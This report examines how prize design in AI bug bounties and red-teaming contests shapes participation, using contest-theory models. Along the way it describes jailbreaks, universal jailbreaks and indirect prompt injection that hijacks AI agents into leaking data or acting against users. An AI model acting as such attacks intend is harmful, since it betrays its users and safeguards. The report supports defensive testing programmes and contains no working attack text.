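# How prize structure affects participation in recurring bug bounties and red-teaming contests for AI systems

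## How AI testing contests pay their testers

Companies that build AI systems pay outsiders to make those systems misbehave and report how they did it. Some of these programs are open all year. Others are contests with a closing date, and many of these recur when a new model needs testing. The sponsor, who funds the prizes, must decide how to divide the money. One large prize can cost the same as many small ones, but the two options may attract different people, keep them testing for different lengths of time, and bring different numbers of them back.

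The bug bounty comes from software security. A company lists the products it wants examined, publishes a scale of rewards and pays outsiders who report genuine flaws. OpenAI opened such a programme in April 2023 and invited security researchers, ethical hackers and "technology enthusiasts" to join. Rewards ran from $200 for a low-severity finding to $20,000 for an exceptional one, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Red-teaming a system means attacking it with its owner's consent to learn where it fails. In a red-teaming contest, many testers attack the same targets over the same days or weeks. ("Tester" here covers anyone who takes part in a bounty or a contest.) The terms are used loosely, and some programmes called bounties have a deadline and a single prize.

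Developers test their own systems too, but a fixed set of attacks becomes outdated. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target and its defences. Inviting outsiders adds more testers, including people no developer would have thought to hire. For example, the top performer on the original contest platform of Gray Swan, an AI security company, was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

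Many of these testers look for jailbreaks, which Quartz (2026) defines as exploits that circumvent a model's built-in safety constraints. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks unlock only minor undesirable behaviour, while others open a wide range of harmful outputs. The broadest is the universal jailbreak, which Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes as a "generalized technique" that reliably gets a model to answer any forbidden question. Judges can't test every possible question, so sponsors require one method to make the model answer every question in a finite set that it should refuse. The other common target is indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user.

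### Five ways to divide $10,000

Suppose a sponsor sets aside a prize fund of $10,000 for one round, and ten testers, A to J, take part. Between them they produce 20 accepted findings. Tester C is also the first to meet a stated test, say a universal jailbreak on a fixed list of questions. The sponsor could pay them in any of these ways:

- **Winner-take-all:** the whole fund goes to the tester or team with the best result.
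- **First-finder prize:** a set sum goes to the first tester who meets the stated test, and later ones get nothing.
- **Rank ladder:** prizes fall with a tester's place on the final ranking. The ladder below pays six places, and ties go to whoever reached the total sooner.
- **Shared pool:** testers divide a sum in proportion to their valid findings.
- **Payment per finding:** each accepted report earns a set price, here $500, whoever else takes part.

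| Tester (accepted findings) | Winner-take-all | First-finder prize | Rank ladder | Shared pool | Payment per finding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (6) | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| B (4) | $0 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| C (3, first to meet the test) | $0 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| D (2) | $0 | $0 | $700 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| E (2) | $0 | $0 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
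| F (1) | $0 | $0 | $300 | $500 | $500 |
| G (1) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| H (1) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| I (0) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| J (0) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Testers who earn something** | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The last two columns match only because 20 findings at $500 each use up the fund exactly. If an eleventh tester submits five more findings, the shared pool pays $400 per finding, and B's share drops from $2,000 to $1,600. With a set price per finding, B still gets $2,000, but the sponsor owes $12,500. The risk of a crowded round therefore falls on the testers under a shared pool and on the sponsor under a set price. The rank ladder cuts B's prize the most, from $2,500 to $1,000, because B slips to third place despite having done the same work. The pool pays more per finding than the set price in a quiet round. If the ten testers had produced only one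 finding between them, it would have earned $10,000 from the pool but $500 at the set price.

Actual programmes do not fit these types exactly. The security company CrowdStrike announced a $100,000 contest for August and September 2026 in three stages, with $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000 for the highest scorer in each, according to IT之家's *CrowdStrike 推出国际 AI 安全挑战赛*. This is close to three winner-take-all contests in a row. Cato Networks, which sells a tool for guarding AI agents, offered $10,000 to each of the first three testers to get past it, according to TechRadar's *This security company is offering $10,000*. The second and third prizes give other testers a reason to continue after the first success, which a single first-finder prize would not. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first tester to clear all ten of its questions with one prompt, and $10,000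 to the first team to do so with several.

### Payment per finding at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside the older Security Bug Bounty, for problems that could do real harm but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Most of the scope concerns agents. A tester can earn money by showing that third-party text can hijack someone's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful, provided the behaviour recurs at least half the time. OpenAI also pays for cases where one of its agents performs disallowed actions on the company's own website at scale, for model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and for ways around its controls on automation and account bans. Other harmful agent behaviour can qualify if the harm is plausible and material. Issues that are easy to find or already widely known earn nothing, according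 to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*.

OpenAI's bounty excludes all jailbreaks, not just its examples of a model using rude language or giving out information that any search engine would find. For certain harms, including biological risk, the company runs separate private campaigns that testers must apply to join. It probably excludes jailbreaks because paying per report requires reports that can be counted and closed. For anything beyond the listed categories, OpenAI asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but a jailbreak may have a thousand close variants and no single fix. The company would have to either pay for every variant, with no natural limit on the total, or repeatedly decide whether two jailbreaks were the same. Some sponsors accept jailbreak reports despite this difficulty. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in its Fable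 5 model through the bounty platform HackerOne.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays per finding, but the amount is not fixed. *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, from SecurityWeek, explains that testers can earn up to $7,500 for a consistently reproducible, high-severity issue with clear steps to mitigate it, and that OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much. Testers therefore know the maximum in advance, but not what a particular finding will earn. Quinn found in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the programme had rewarded two reports in its first few days, at an average of $500. Two reports are too few to judge by, but OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty, which had rewarded 417, paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months, about 0.6 per cent of its $100,000 maximum. A programme that pays per finding can therefore advertise a maximum as large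 as any grand prize while paying nearly all its testers small sums.

### Entry, effort and retention

"Participation" can mean at least three things, and a change in prizes may raise one while lowering another. Entry is the decision to take part in a round. Effort is the time or work a tester puts in after entering, which researchers measure in hours, attempts or submissions. Retention is the share of one round's testers who take part in the next.

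Published figures often don't separate how many people enter a contest from how much effort they put in. Gray Swan's community has about 15,000 members, but Kahn makes clear that this is the number of people in its Discord channel, so it measures neither entry nor effort. The Gray Swan contest that CAISI helped to analyse had a little over 400 participants, who made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. That is roughly 600 attempts per participant, but the average doesn't show whether the attempts were spread evenly or a small group made nearly all of them.

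New entrants can also mask low retention. If a contest has 400 testers in each of two rounds, all of them may have returned, or only 100 may have returned alongside 300 beginners. In the second case, retention is 25 per cent and the second group knows much less than the first.

### What the sponsor is buying

A sponsor that wants the best single finding learns more from one universal jailbreak than from fifty ways to make a model swear. It loses little if most testers quit early, as long as the one who can find that jailbreak stays. A sponsor that wants coverage needs many different breaks, spread over many models and situations. A break is one accepted case of a model showing a listed unsafe behaviour. Even unimpressive breaks are useful to this sponsor, because each one can go into later tests. CAISI, for instance, receives data from the contest it helped to analyse and plans to use them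 to improve its own security measurements.

Some sponsors hope that testers will find nothing. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a programme that challenged testers to find universal jailbreaks in safety classifiers (filters meant to block dangerous exchanges) that the company had not yet deployed publicly. The classifiers were part of the protections that Anthropic was preparing to meet a standard in its own policy on releasing more capable models. An unclaimed prize in such a programme is good news for the sponsor, but how good depends on how hard testers tried to win it.

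Suppose a flaw exists, and each hour of skilled work has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that *n* hours turn up nothing is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 60 per cent after 50 hours and about 5 per cent after 300. Testers would therefore probably find nothing in 50 hours even if the safeguard were flawed. A sponsor who initially put the chance of a flaw at 50 per cent should still put it at 38 per cent after 50 fruitless hours, and at just under 5 per cent after 300. Hours from people with no real chance of finding the flaw add nothing to this count. In practice, fruitless hours are weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies, because testers try the same obvious ideas first, so their hours are not independent.

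None of the five payment types pays testers for unsuccessful searches. Testers I and J earned nothing in any column of the table, though they may have worked as long as A did. That is fair enough if the sponsor wants findings. But a sponsor that wants reassurance is trying to buy the hours that skilled testers spend finding nothing, and the only incentive it offers for those hours is the chance of a prize that nobody will win if the safeguard is sound.

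### What changes when the contest runs again

Unlike a one-off contest, a recurring one is affected by what the last round did to its testers, and the task has usually changed by the next round as well. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when the company opened its platform in September 2024, the weakest models gave way within minutes and clever testers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended ones within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust, and the targets are now agents in elaborate simulated settings, which take more technical skill to attack. Testers therefore succeed less often for the same prize. Sponsors can respond by raising the reward. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological questions to $50,000 in July 2026, when it turned a bounty on one model into a continuing programme.

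Few testers know how they compare with the others in a contest's first round. Afterwards, a tester who did well knows that the top prize is within reach, while one who found a single flaw and came seventh can estimate their likely winnings next time if the contest pays only the top six. Some of those who leave will have no talent for the work, and the sponsor loses little when they go. Others will be capable testers who reasonably concluded that they were unlikely to beat the strongest competitors.

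Replacing them takes money and time. Fredrikson says the pool of people able and willing to test frontier models has shrunk, and that his community of 15,000 would be shrinking too if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep it engaged. He has a business interest in saying so, and membership of a chat channel is weak evidence that someone will enter the next contest. Still, the company has acted on this belief. Its relaunched platform offers beginners' challenges between the major competitions, training certificates, and a way for top performers to get invitations to paid work.

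Organisers can use cash to reward testers directly for returning. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI added a five-tier loyalty scheme to its Security Bug Bounty in November 2026, with larger bonuses at the higher tiers. In the best case, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, a $100,000 finding is multiplied by 1.30 because the feature is new and by 1.15 for a good report, and a tester on the top tier receives $171,925. The loyalty multiplier must therefore also be 1.15, so years of returning raise the payout by as much as one well-written report. Because the bonus applies only to findings, a loyal tester who finds nothing still earns nothing.

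## Theory of effort: one large prize or several smaller ones

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies how people spend effort competing for prizes. Much of it covers the simple case in which the number of testers and the prize fund are fixed and the sponsor chooses only how to split the fund. The best split depends most on how unequal the testers' skills are, how quickly extra work becomes more burdensome to them, and how luck affects the ranking.

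### The gap between winning and losing

The usual starting point is a model by Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, which appeared as a journal article in 1981. Two equally able workers compete for a winner's prize, W₁, and a loser's prize, W₂. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and the larger output wins. A little more effort is worthwhile as long as the improved chance of winning, multiplied by the difference between the prizes, exceeds its cost. Both workers therefore stop at the point where

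(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = the cost of one more unit of effort.

The term g(0) measures how likely luck is to leave the two workers nearly tied, the only case where a little more effort changes who wins.

The prizes affect effort in this equation only through the gap between them. Suppose two testers compete for $10,000. The gap is $10,000 if the winner takes everything, but $5,000 if the sponsor pays $7,500 and $2,500, which makes extra effort worth half as much. Each tester can count on the $2,500 without doing any work, so it may persuade them to enter but gives them no reason to try harder. Luck also weakens the incentive. If luck follows a bell curve, doubling its standard deviation halves g(0), and the sponsor needs twice the gap to get the same effort.

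Lazear and Rosen also compare prizes with piece rates, the equivalent of paying per finding. If the workers are equally able and indifferent to risk, a well-designed contest produces the same effort as a well-chosen piece rate. The choice then depends on what the employer can measure, because a piece rate requires measuring what each person produced, while a contest requires only judging who did better. A sponsor who can tell which of two jailbreaks is broader, but can't put a price on either, has a reason to prefer a contest.

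With more than two workers, competition between employers in the model determines only the first and last prizes. Many different sets of middle prizes work equally well, so the model is little help in deciding how to divide a fund among many people.

### Private skill and no luck

In 1902, the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between first and second place in a competition. He proposed a ratio of three to one but never said what the organiser was trying to achieve. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) assumes the organiser wants to get the most total effort from a fixed prize fund.

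The model is an all-pay contest, in which everyone bears the cost of their own effort whether or not they win. Contestants know their own ability but only the distribution of their rivals' ability. They are indifferent to risk and choose their effort at the same time. Luck plays no part, so whoever works hardest comes first. Higher ability lowers the cost of effort by the same proportion at every level of effort. The number of contestants is fixed, so the model, unlike models of entry, doesn't include the decision to take part.

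A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the most able contestants, because they are the most likely to win it. A larger second prize has mixed effects. The weakest contestant almost never wins it, and neither does the strongest, who nearly always comes first. Contestants of middling or lower ability work harder for it, but strong contestants work less hard because they now lose less by missing first place.

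Moldovanu and Sela prove that a sponsor should put the whole fund into one prize if the cost of effort is linear (each hour is as hard as the one before) or concave (each further hour is easier than the last). In those cases, whatever the distribution of ability, splitting the fund reduces effort among the most able contestants by more than it raises effort among the rest. If the cost is convex (each further hour is harder than the last), two or more prizes may do better.

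### A contest with three testers

A small example shows the size of these effects. It uses a setting Glazer and Hassin studied in 1988, with linear costs and abilities that range down to zero.

Three testers compete for a prize fund of 1. Each has a private ability *t*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A tester's payoff is *t* times the prize won, minus effort. A tester with *t* = 0.25 therefore needs four times the expected prize to justify the same effort as a tester with *t* = 1.

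Suppose first that the winner takes everything. Abler testers work harder, so a tester of ability *t* beats any one rival with probability *t* and both with probability *t*². Now imagine that this tester considers working as hard as someone of ability *s* would. The chance of winning becomes *s*², and the expected payoff is *ts*² − *b*(*s*), where *b*(*s*) is the effort that ability *s* calls for. In equilibrium, nobody gains by copying a different ability, so this payoff must be highest at *s* = *t*. Setting its slope to zero there gives *b*′(*t*) = 2*t*². A tester with no ability does no work, so

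*b*(*t*) = (2/3)*t*³.

The average of *t*³ is 1/4, which makes the average effort 1/6 per tester and the expected total 0.50.

Now let the sponsor pay two prizes of one half. A tester wins one of them unless both rivals are abler, which has probability (1 − *t*)². The chance of a prize is therefore 2*t* − *t*². The same reasoning gives *b*′(*t*) = *t* − *t*², so

*b*(*t*) = ½(*t*² − (2/3)*t*³).

Average effort is now 1/12 per tester and the expected total is 0.25. Splitting the fund has halved the total.

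| Ability *t* | Effort with one prize | Effort with two equal prizes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

Testers below *t* = 0.5 work harder under two prizes than under one, and those above work less. A tester at 0.25 increases effort by about 0.016, while one at 0.75 reduces it by a much larger 0.141. Under one prize, about 37 per cent of testers work harder than anyone does under two.

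A sponsor might care less about total effort than about how many testers do a useful minimum. If that minimum is 0.03, the share of testers who reach it rises from about 64 per cent under one prize to about 73 per cent under two. But for any minimum above 0.083, splitting the fund lowers the share. At 0.10, for example, it falls from about 47 per cent to about 43 per cent.

Splitting the prize matters even more to a sponsor who wants the best single finding, because the strongest of the three testers' average effort falls from 0.33 under one prize to 0.13 under two. The middle tester's average falls from 0.13 to 0.08. The weakest tester's average is 0.03 either way, because the extra effort when that tester is very weak offsets the lost effort when all three are strong.

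In this example, expected total effort is half the first prize, whatever the second prize is. A sponsor who kept the first prize at 1 and added a second would get no more total effort, because the weaker testers would do more and the stronger ones would do less by the same amount.

### When extra hours cost more

Convex costs change the result because they make each additional hour of work more burdensome than the last. A second prize moves effort from strong testers to weak ones. If the strong testers were already working long hours, giving up a few of them relieves as much burden as many extra hours would add for someone who had barely started.

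Moldovanu and Sela work through a case with three contestants in which cost rises with the square of effort. The most able contestant is at most twice as efficient as the least able. The best split of the prize money is then about 63 per cent for first place and 37 per cent for second. Their equations imply that this split produces only about 4 per cent more total effort than a single prize.

In the three-tester contest above, where abilities run down to zero, a second prize lowers total effort even if cost rises with the square of effort. Splitting the fund equally cuts total effort by about 20 per cent. Suppose more generally that cost equals effort raised to the power *k*, and that a small amount is moved from the first prize to the second. The cost that a tester is willing to bear changes in proportion to *t*² − 2*t*³. This change turns into effort at a rate proportional to *t* raised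 to the power 3/*k* − 3, which is greatest for weak testers. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all abilities gives a positive total only if *k* is greater than 3, which means that doubling effort makes it more than eight times as costly.

In some activities, effort may well get harder at a sharply increasing rate. Moldovanu and Sela mention that the economist Avinash Dixit offered $20 to the student who kept clapping longest at the end of his game theory course. They report that in their "experimental tests" pain rose at a sharply increasing rate with clapping time, and they recommend several prizes.

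A second prize encourages weak contestants, but it can still be useful when the sponsor can screen them out. Moldovanu and Sela add an entry fee to their squared-cost example and find that the best fee with a single prize is zero, and that two prizes without a fee still produce more effort. So a sponsor that vets its testers, as OpenAI does for its biology programmes, could still have a use for a second prize if the remaining testers find long hours burdensome enough. Moldovanu and Sela also conjecture, but don't prove, that several prizes would be best when contestants dislike risk strongly enough.

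### Equally able testers

Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, found that when contestants are equally able and have convex costs of effort, making the prizes more unequal always discourages effort, as does adding contestants or scaling up the competition. Under these conditions, a single large prize draws less effort than several smaller ones.

Contestants in this model know each other's abilities, and luck again plays no part. A rival could beat any predictable level of effort by doing slightly more, so each contestant chooses effort at random from a range. Take three equally able testers, a prize fund of 1 and costs equal to effort squared. With one prize, each tester's effort is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the expected total is 1.50. Splitting the fund into two equal prizes narrows the range to between 0 and 0.71 and raises the expected total to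 about 1.67. The sponsor loses the highest efforts, which carried high costs for the testers, but testers less often make very little effort.

If costs were linear instead, the total would be 1.00 under either split. On average, equally able testers incur effort costs equal to the whole fund, however the sponsor divides it, and the shape of the cost curve determines how much effort those costs represent. Baranski and Goel (2025) note in *The effect of competition in contests* that, with strictly convex costs, the most productive split gives equal prizes to everyone except the person in last place.

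### Luck and the hazard rate

*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin 2018, published in 2020) also assumes equally able contestants but includes luck, so each result is the contestant's effort plus a random draw. Because everyone chooses the same effort in equilibrium, luck alone decides the final order. Extra effort helps a contestant only if it moves them past someone slightly luckier. The incentive therefore depends on how closely results cluster around the ranks where the prize changes.

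The bunching depends on the hazard rate, a term from the study of lifetimes. For a machine that has lasted ten years, the hazard rate is the chance that it fails in the next moment. For luck, it is the fraction of testers who get only slightly further, among all those whose luck has reached a certain level. If that fraction rises with the level, testers with exceptional luck are unlikely to be much luckier still, so the luckiest finish close together. If it falls, someone who has already been very lucky may well turn out to be far luckier still, and the leaders finish far apart.

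The sponsor must weigh this against the cost of each gap between prizes. Making third place worth a dollar more than fourth means paying each of the top three a dollar more, because a better rank can't earn less. Incentive and cost balance when the hazard rate is constant. The average distance between first and second is then three times that between third and fourth, so a one-dollar gap between the third and fourth prizes creates three times as much incentive as one between the first and second. It also costs three times as much, so any split that leaves the last contestant with nothing is equally good.

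Drugov and Ryvkin show that one prize produces the most effort when the hazard rate rises, as it does for the bell curve. When it falls, the sponsor should pay equal prizes to everyone except the last-place contestant. When it rises and then falls, the best split is usually in between, with equal prizes for some number of top finishers. In such cases, the best number of prizes grows with the number of contestants and is always more than one in a large enough contest.

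Suppose ten testers draw their luck from a distribution in which one draw in ten exceeds 10 and one in a hundred exceeds 100. The hazard rate falls throughout. Typical draws for the top three would be about 11, 5.5 and 3.7, and for the bottom two about 1.2 and 1.1. No realistic amount of work lets the runner-up catch the leader, but a small effort can lift someone out of last place. According to Drugov and Ryvkin's formula, a little extra effort earns five times as much under nine equal prizes as under one. This case is extreme because the distribution's tail is so heavy that it has no finite average. They also work out two milder cases with ten contestants, in which the hazard rate rises and then falls. The best number of equal prizes is four or five in one case and three in the other.

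Costs are always convex in Drugov and Ryvkin's model, and they affect how hard people work but not which prize split is best. The best split depends on the shape of the luck distribution, whereas in Fang, Noe and Strack's model, which has no luck, it depends on the shape of the costs. A rank ladder, in which prizes decline smoothly with rank, is never uniquely best under a falling or a rising hazard rate. It may be useful when contestants dislike risk, which Drugov and Ryvkin leave out.

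### Why private differences in skill matter

With linear costs and equally able contestants, the split makes no difference, yet Moldovanu and Sela find that a single prize is strictly best. Baranski and Goel explain this apparent conflict by studying contests in which ability can take any finite number of levels. With one level, contestants are equally able, and with many levels the contest approximates Moldovanu and Sela's model.

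One theoretical result is that any private difference in ability, however small, makes winner-take-all the unique best choice under linear or concave costs. Strong contestants then expect to gain from taking part because they can beat weaker rivals without putting in effort worth the full prize. A larger first prize makes them compete harder with one another. Equally able contestants have no such advantage, and their expected gain is zero under every split.

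The difference between the splits can still be tiny when abilities are nearly equal. The table below shows how total effort in the three-person cases already described changes when the sponsor replaces one prize with two equal ones.

| Abilities of the three testers | Linear cost | Cost equal to effort squared |
|---|---:|---:|
| All equal | 0% | +11% |
| Ablest at most twice as efficient as the weakest | −15% | +4% |
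| Ranging from zero to the maximum | −50% | −20% |

Splitting the fund works better when costs are strongly convex, while a single prize works better when skill is very unequal. Baranski and Goel have no general rule for contests that combine convex costs with private differences in skill, so the sponsor needs rough estimates of both.

Their model also addresses how to divide the money left over once the first prize is fixed, as when a sponsor has chosen a headline figure for publicity. Suppose that ten testers have linear costs and that each is either strong or weak. If more than eight-ninths of the population is weak, moving money from lower to higher places among the remaining prizes reduces effort, so an even spread over second to ninth place is best. If fewer than two-ninths are weak, it is better to concentrate the money near the top.

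Goel (2022), in *Optimal grading contests*, finds the same pattern when ability can take any value. Raising a middle prize makes less able people work harder and the most able work less hard, so the effect on average effort depends on which group is larger. Even when most participants are less able, though, adding a dollar to the first prize produces more total effort than adding it to any other prize. The case for spreading the remaining money across smaller prizes therefore depends on the sponsor having a reason not to raise the first prize further.

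### Which assumptions fit jailbreak hunting

Testers probably differ widely in their skill at finding jailbreaks. Some have years of practice and their own software, while others join out of curiosity. This puts most open contests closer to the bottom row of the table than the top, so a single prize, or at least a large first prize, is the better way to maximise total effort. The case is even stronger if the sponsor wants a universal jailbreak, because the most skilled testers are the most likely to find one and lose the most incentive when the prize money is split.

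In some standard contest models, unequal ability can raise total effort as well as lower it. People often cite the discouragement effect, in which contestants try less because they expect a stronger rival to win, as a reason to match contestants by ability. But Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the effect has no robust theoretical basis in contests held only once. In the models above, a large first prize has an advantage because of how strong testers respond to it, even though weak testers do almost nothing.

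At least for people who test by hand, though, each extra hour is harder to spare than the last, which is a reason to split the fund. The first few hours replace an evening's leisure, while the fortieth hour in a week takes time from sleep or a job. But in the three-tester contest, the burden on testers had to rise very steeply, faster than the cube of their effort, before a second prize raised total effort. Part-time testers might be near that threshold in a weekend contest. Over several weeks they can spread out their hours, so the burden rises more slowly.

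For testers who automate their work, cost may be concave when the sponsor measures effort in attempts, even if it is convex in hours. Writing a program that generates and submits attempts takes days, but the ten-thousandth attempt takes little more than computing time. Inferring the cost curve from attempt counts, such as those in the contest CAISI helped analyse, therefore requires knowing how many of the attempts a program generated.

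Luck matters a great deal in this work, and the prize structure that the theory favours depends on how luck is distributed as well as how much there is. In a contest that scores testers by the number of breaks across many models and scenarios, each score is the sum of many small pieces of luck, so scores tend towards a bell curve. This distribution has a rising hazard rate, which favours one prize. The search for a universal jailbreak may be closer to the heavy-tailed case, since one tester can stumble on a method that works almost everywhere while the rest find little. That would favour spreading the money widely.

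Equal prizes for everyone but the last tester are hard to award in a hunt for a universal jailbreak, the contest that seems to call for them. They motivate people only if the sponsor can tell the last tester from the second-last, but most testers may submit nothing that works, and a judge has no sound way to rank them. A sponsor could score partial progress, such as the number of forbidden questions that a method gets answered, and pay several testers on that basis. If it paid everyone who signed up, people with no intention of testing would enter too, and the fixed number of contestants in Drugov and Ryvkin's model would no longer be a reasonable approximation.

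Their model also leaves out differences in skill, while Moldovanu and Sela's leaves out luck. Real contests have both, and luck can weaken the link between ability and prizes on which the case for a single prize depends. If luck means that the best tester in a field wins only one time in five, raising the first prize gives that tester much less extra incentive than in the three-tester example, where a tester of the highest possible ability always wins. Laboratory experiments can test whether people respond to prizes as precisely as these equilibria require, because experimenters can fix ability, cost and luck in advance and vary only the split.

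## Theory of entry: who takes part when the flaw may not exist

The models of effort fix the number of testers in advance. In an open contest, people also decide whether to take part, and they have to read the rules, set up an account and get to know the target before they can earn anything. A prize split that gets the most work out of ten testers is a poor choice if only three are willing to enter. Entry is even harder to predict when a sponsor offers money for a universal jailbreak of a well-defended model, because nobody knows whether one exists.

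### Entry as a lottery

The simplest model of entry is the lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each tester's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's effort, as if each hour of work bought a ticket. Suppose the prize is V, effort is measured in dollars, and *n* equally able testers take part. A tester who puts in *x* while each rival puts in *y* expects to gain

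V × *x* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*) − *x*.

In equilibrium each tester puts in V(*n* − 1)/*n*². Each wins with probability 1/*n*, so the expected gain is V/*n* − V(*n* − 1)/*n*², which simplifies to V/*n*².

If entering costs F, another tester gains by joining only while V/*n*² is at least F. The contest therefore supports about √(V/F) entrants. With a $10,000 prize and a $100 entry cost, that is ten entrants. Each puts in $900 of effort and wins $1,000 on average, which leaves $100 to cover the cost of entering.

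Because of the square root, a sponsor has to quadruple the prize to double the number of entrants. Cutting the entry cost from $100 to $25, perhaps with clearer rules and a practice target, would also bring in 20 testers without adding to the prize fund. But total effort would rise only from $9,000 to $9,500, because each tester would have a smaller chance of winning and would work less.

*From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general version in which the chance of winning is proportional to effort raised to a power τ. The higher τ is, the more reliably the hardest worker wins. Lowering τ from one to one half lets the same $10,000 support 50 entrants, but total effort drops to $4,900. In an all-pay contest, the opposite extreme, the hardest worker always wins. Two equally able testers with linear costs then expect to gain nothing, so the second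 has no reason to pay even a small entry cost. In this model, luck therefore increases entry but reduces effort.

If findings arrive at random, at a rate proportional to hours worked, a first-finder prize resembles the lottery with τ equal to one, because the first finding is equally likely to come from any hour of anyone's work.

If the sponsor replaces the single prize with a pool that testers share in proportion to effort, a tester who does a tenth of the work gets a tenth of the money for certain, instead of a one-in-ten chance of all of it. For any given level of effort, the average payment is the same as under the single prize, so testers who care only about averages enter and work as before. In this model, sharing can therefore raise participation only if testers dislike risk or if it changes what they believe about their chances.

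Risk aversion could matter a good deal to people with little money. If a tester's satisfaction rises with the square root of their wealth, a common way to represent moderate risk aversion, a one-in-ten chance of $10,000 is worth about $846 to them when they have $10,000 in savings, but only about $517 when they have $1,000. A certain $1,000 from the pool is worth $1,000 in both cases. Glazer and Hassin's 1988 paper, as Deng, Gafni and colleagues summarise it, recommends equal prizes for everyone but the last-placed contestant when people value each extra dollar less than the one before.

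### When testers choose only whether to enter

Some testers may not adjust their effort to the prize at all. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2014) studies contests in which people decide only whether to enter, and everyone who enters does their best work. *V* is again the total prize money, but *c* is the full cost of taking part, including the work itself, and is the same for everyone. Each tester knows how good their own submission would be and enters only if it would be above some level of quality.

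Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that, for any sponsor who wants more and better submissions, the best contest pays equal prizes to some number of top finishers and nothing to anyone else. This is because the weakest entrant, who is only just willing to take part, ranks below all the others and so would win a contest with a single prize only if nobody else entered.

Suppose many people could enter and *m* of them do so on average. The chance that the weakest entrant faces no rivals is then e^(−*m*), where e is about 2.72. With one prize, the weakest entrant breaks even when V × e^(−*m*) = *c*, so the expected number of entrants is the natural logarithm of V/*c*. With two equal prizes, the weakest entrant wins half as much but can still win against one rival. The expected prize becomes (V/2) × e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*), which is larger than before whenever *m* is greater than one. Two prizes therefore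 attract more entrants than one if a single prize would draw more than one entrant on average, which happens when V/*c* exceeds e.

With a $10,000 fund and a $2,000 cost of taking part (V/*c* = 5), one prize draws 1.61 entrants on average, two equal prizes draw 2.02, three draw 2.29 and four draw 2.30. Five prizes of $2,000 would draw nobody, because each would only just cover the cost and no one is sure of winning. Four prizes of $2,500 are therefore best, though barely better than three.

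The gap widens quickly as the fund grows relative to the cost. If taking part costs $100, one $10,000 prize draws about 4.6 entrants, while the best split, roughly 95 prizes of a little over $100, draws about 80. A sponsor who wants only the best single finding gains little from the extra 75 or so, because they are all weaker than the testers who would have come anyway. Extra entry helps that sponsor only by reducing the chance that no one enters. Splitting the fund cuts that chance from 20 to 10 per cent when V/*c* is 5, but when V/*c* is 100 it is only 1 per cent even with a single prize. A sponsor who wants coverage has much more to gain from spreading the money.

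Ghosh and Kleinberg also let the cost of taking part vary from person to person and relate to quality in any way. No simple rule gives the best contest in that case, but they show that a winner-take-all contest always gets at least a third of the highest average top quality that any prize split could achieve. It does at least as well as the best contest does with high-cost testers alone, and at least half as well as that contest does with low-cost testers alone. The guarantee is weak, but it requires no knowledge of who the testers are.

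### Knowing your own rank

The case for equal prizes depends on testers knowing how good they are before they enter. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) describes a different contest, studied by Sarne and Lepioshkin in 2017, in which everyone has the same cost and luck determines the quality of a submission only after the decision to enter. In that contest, winner-take-all draws the most participation.

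When testers don't know how they will rank, nobody expects to come last, and every entrant has the same chance at the top prize. Splitting the fund then lowers the expected payout, because the lower prizes go unpaid if too few people enter. The table gives the expected number of entrants when V/*c* is 5 and the pool of possible entrants is large.

| | One prize | Four equal prizes |
|---|---:|---:|
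| Testers know their quality before entering | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Testers learn their quality only afterwards | 4.97 | 4.05 |

A recurring contest probably moves from the bottom row towards the top row. Newcomers in the first round have little idea how they compare, so a single prize could draw the larger field. Once the sponsor has published a few rankings, most regulars know whether they can win. Entry then drops under both designs, but much more under winner-take-all. This comparison is an inference from two one-round models, which don't cover how testers act on what they learned in earlier rounds.

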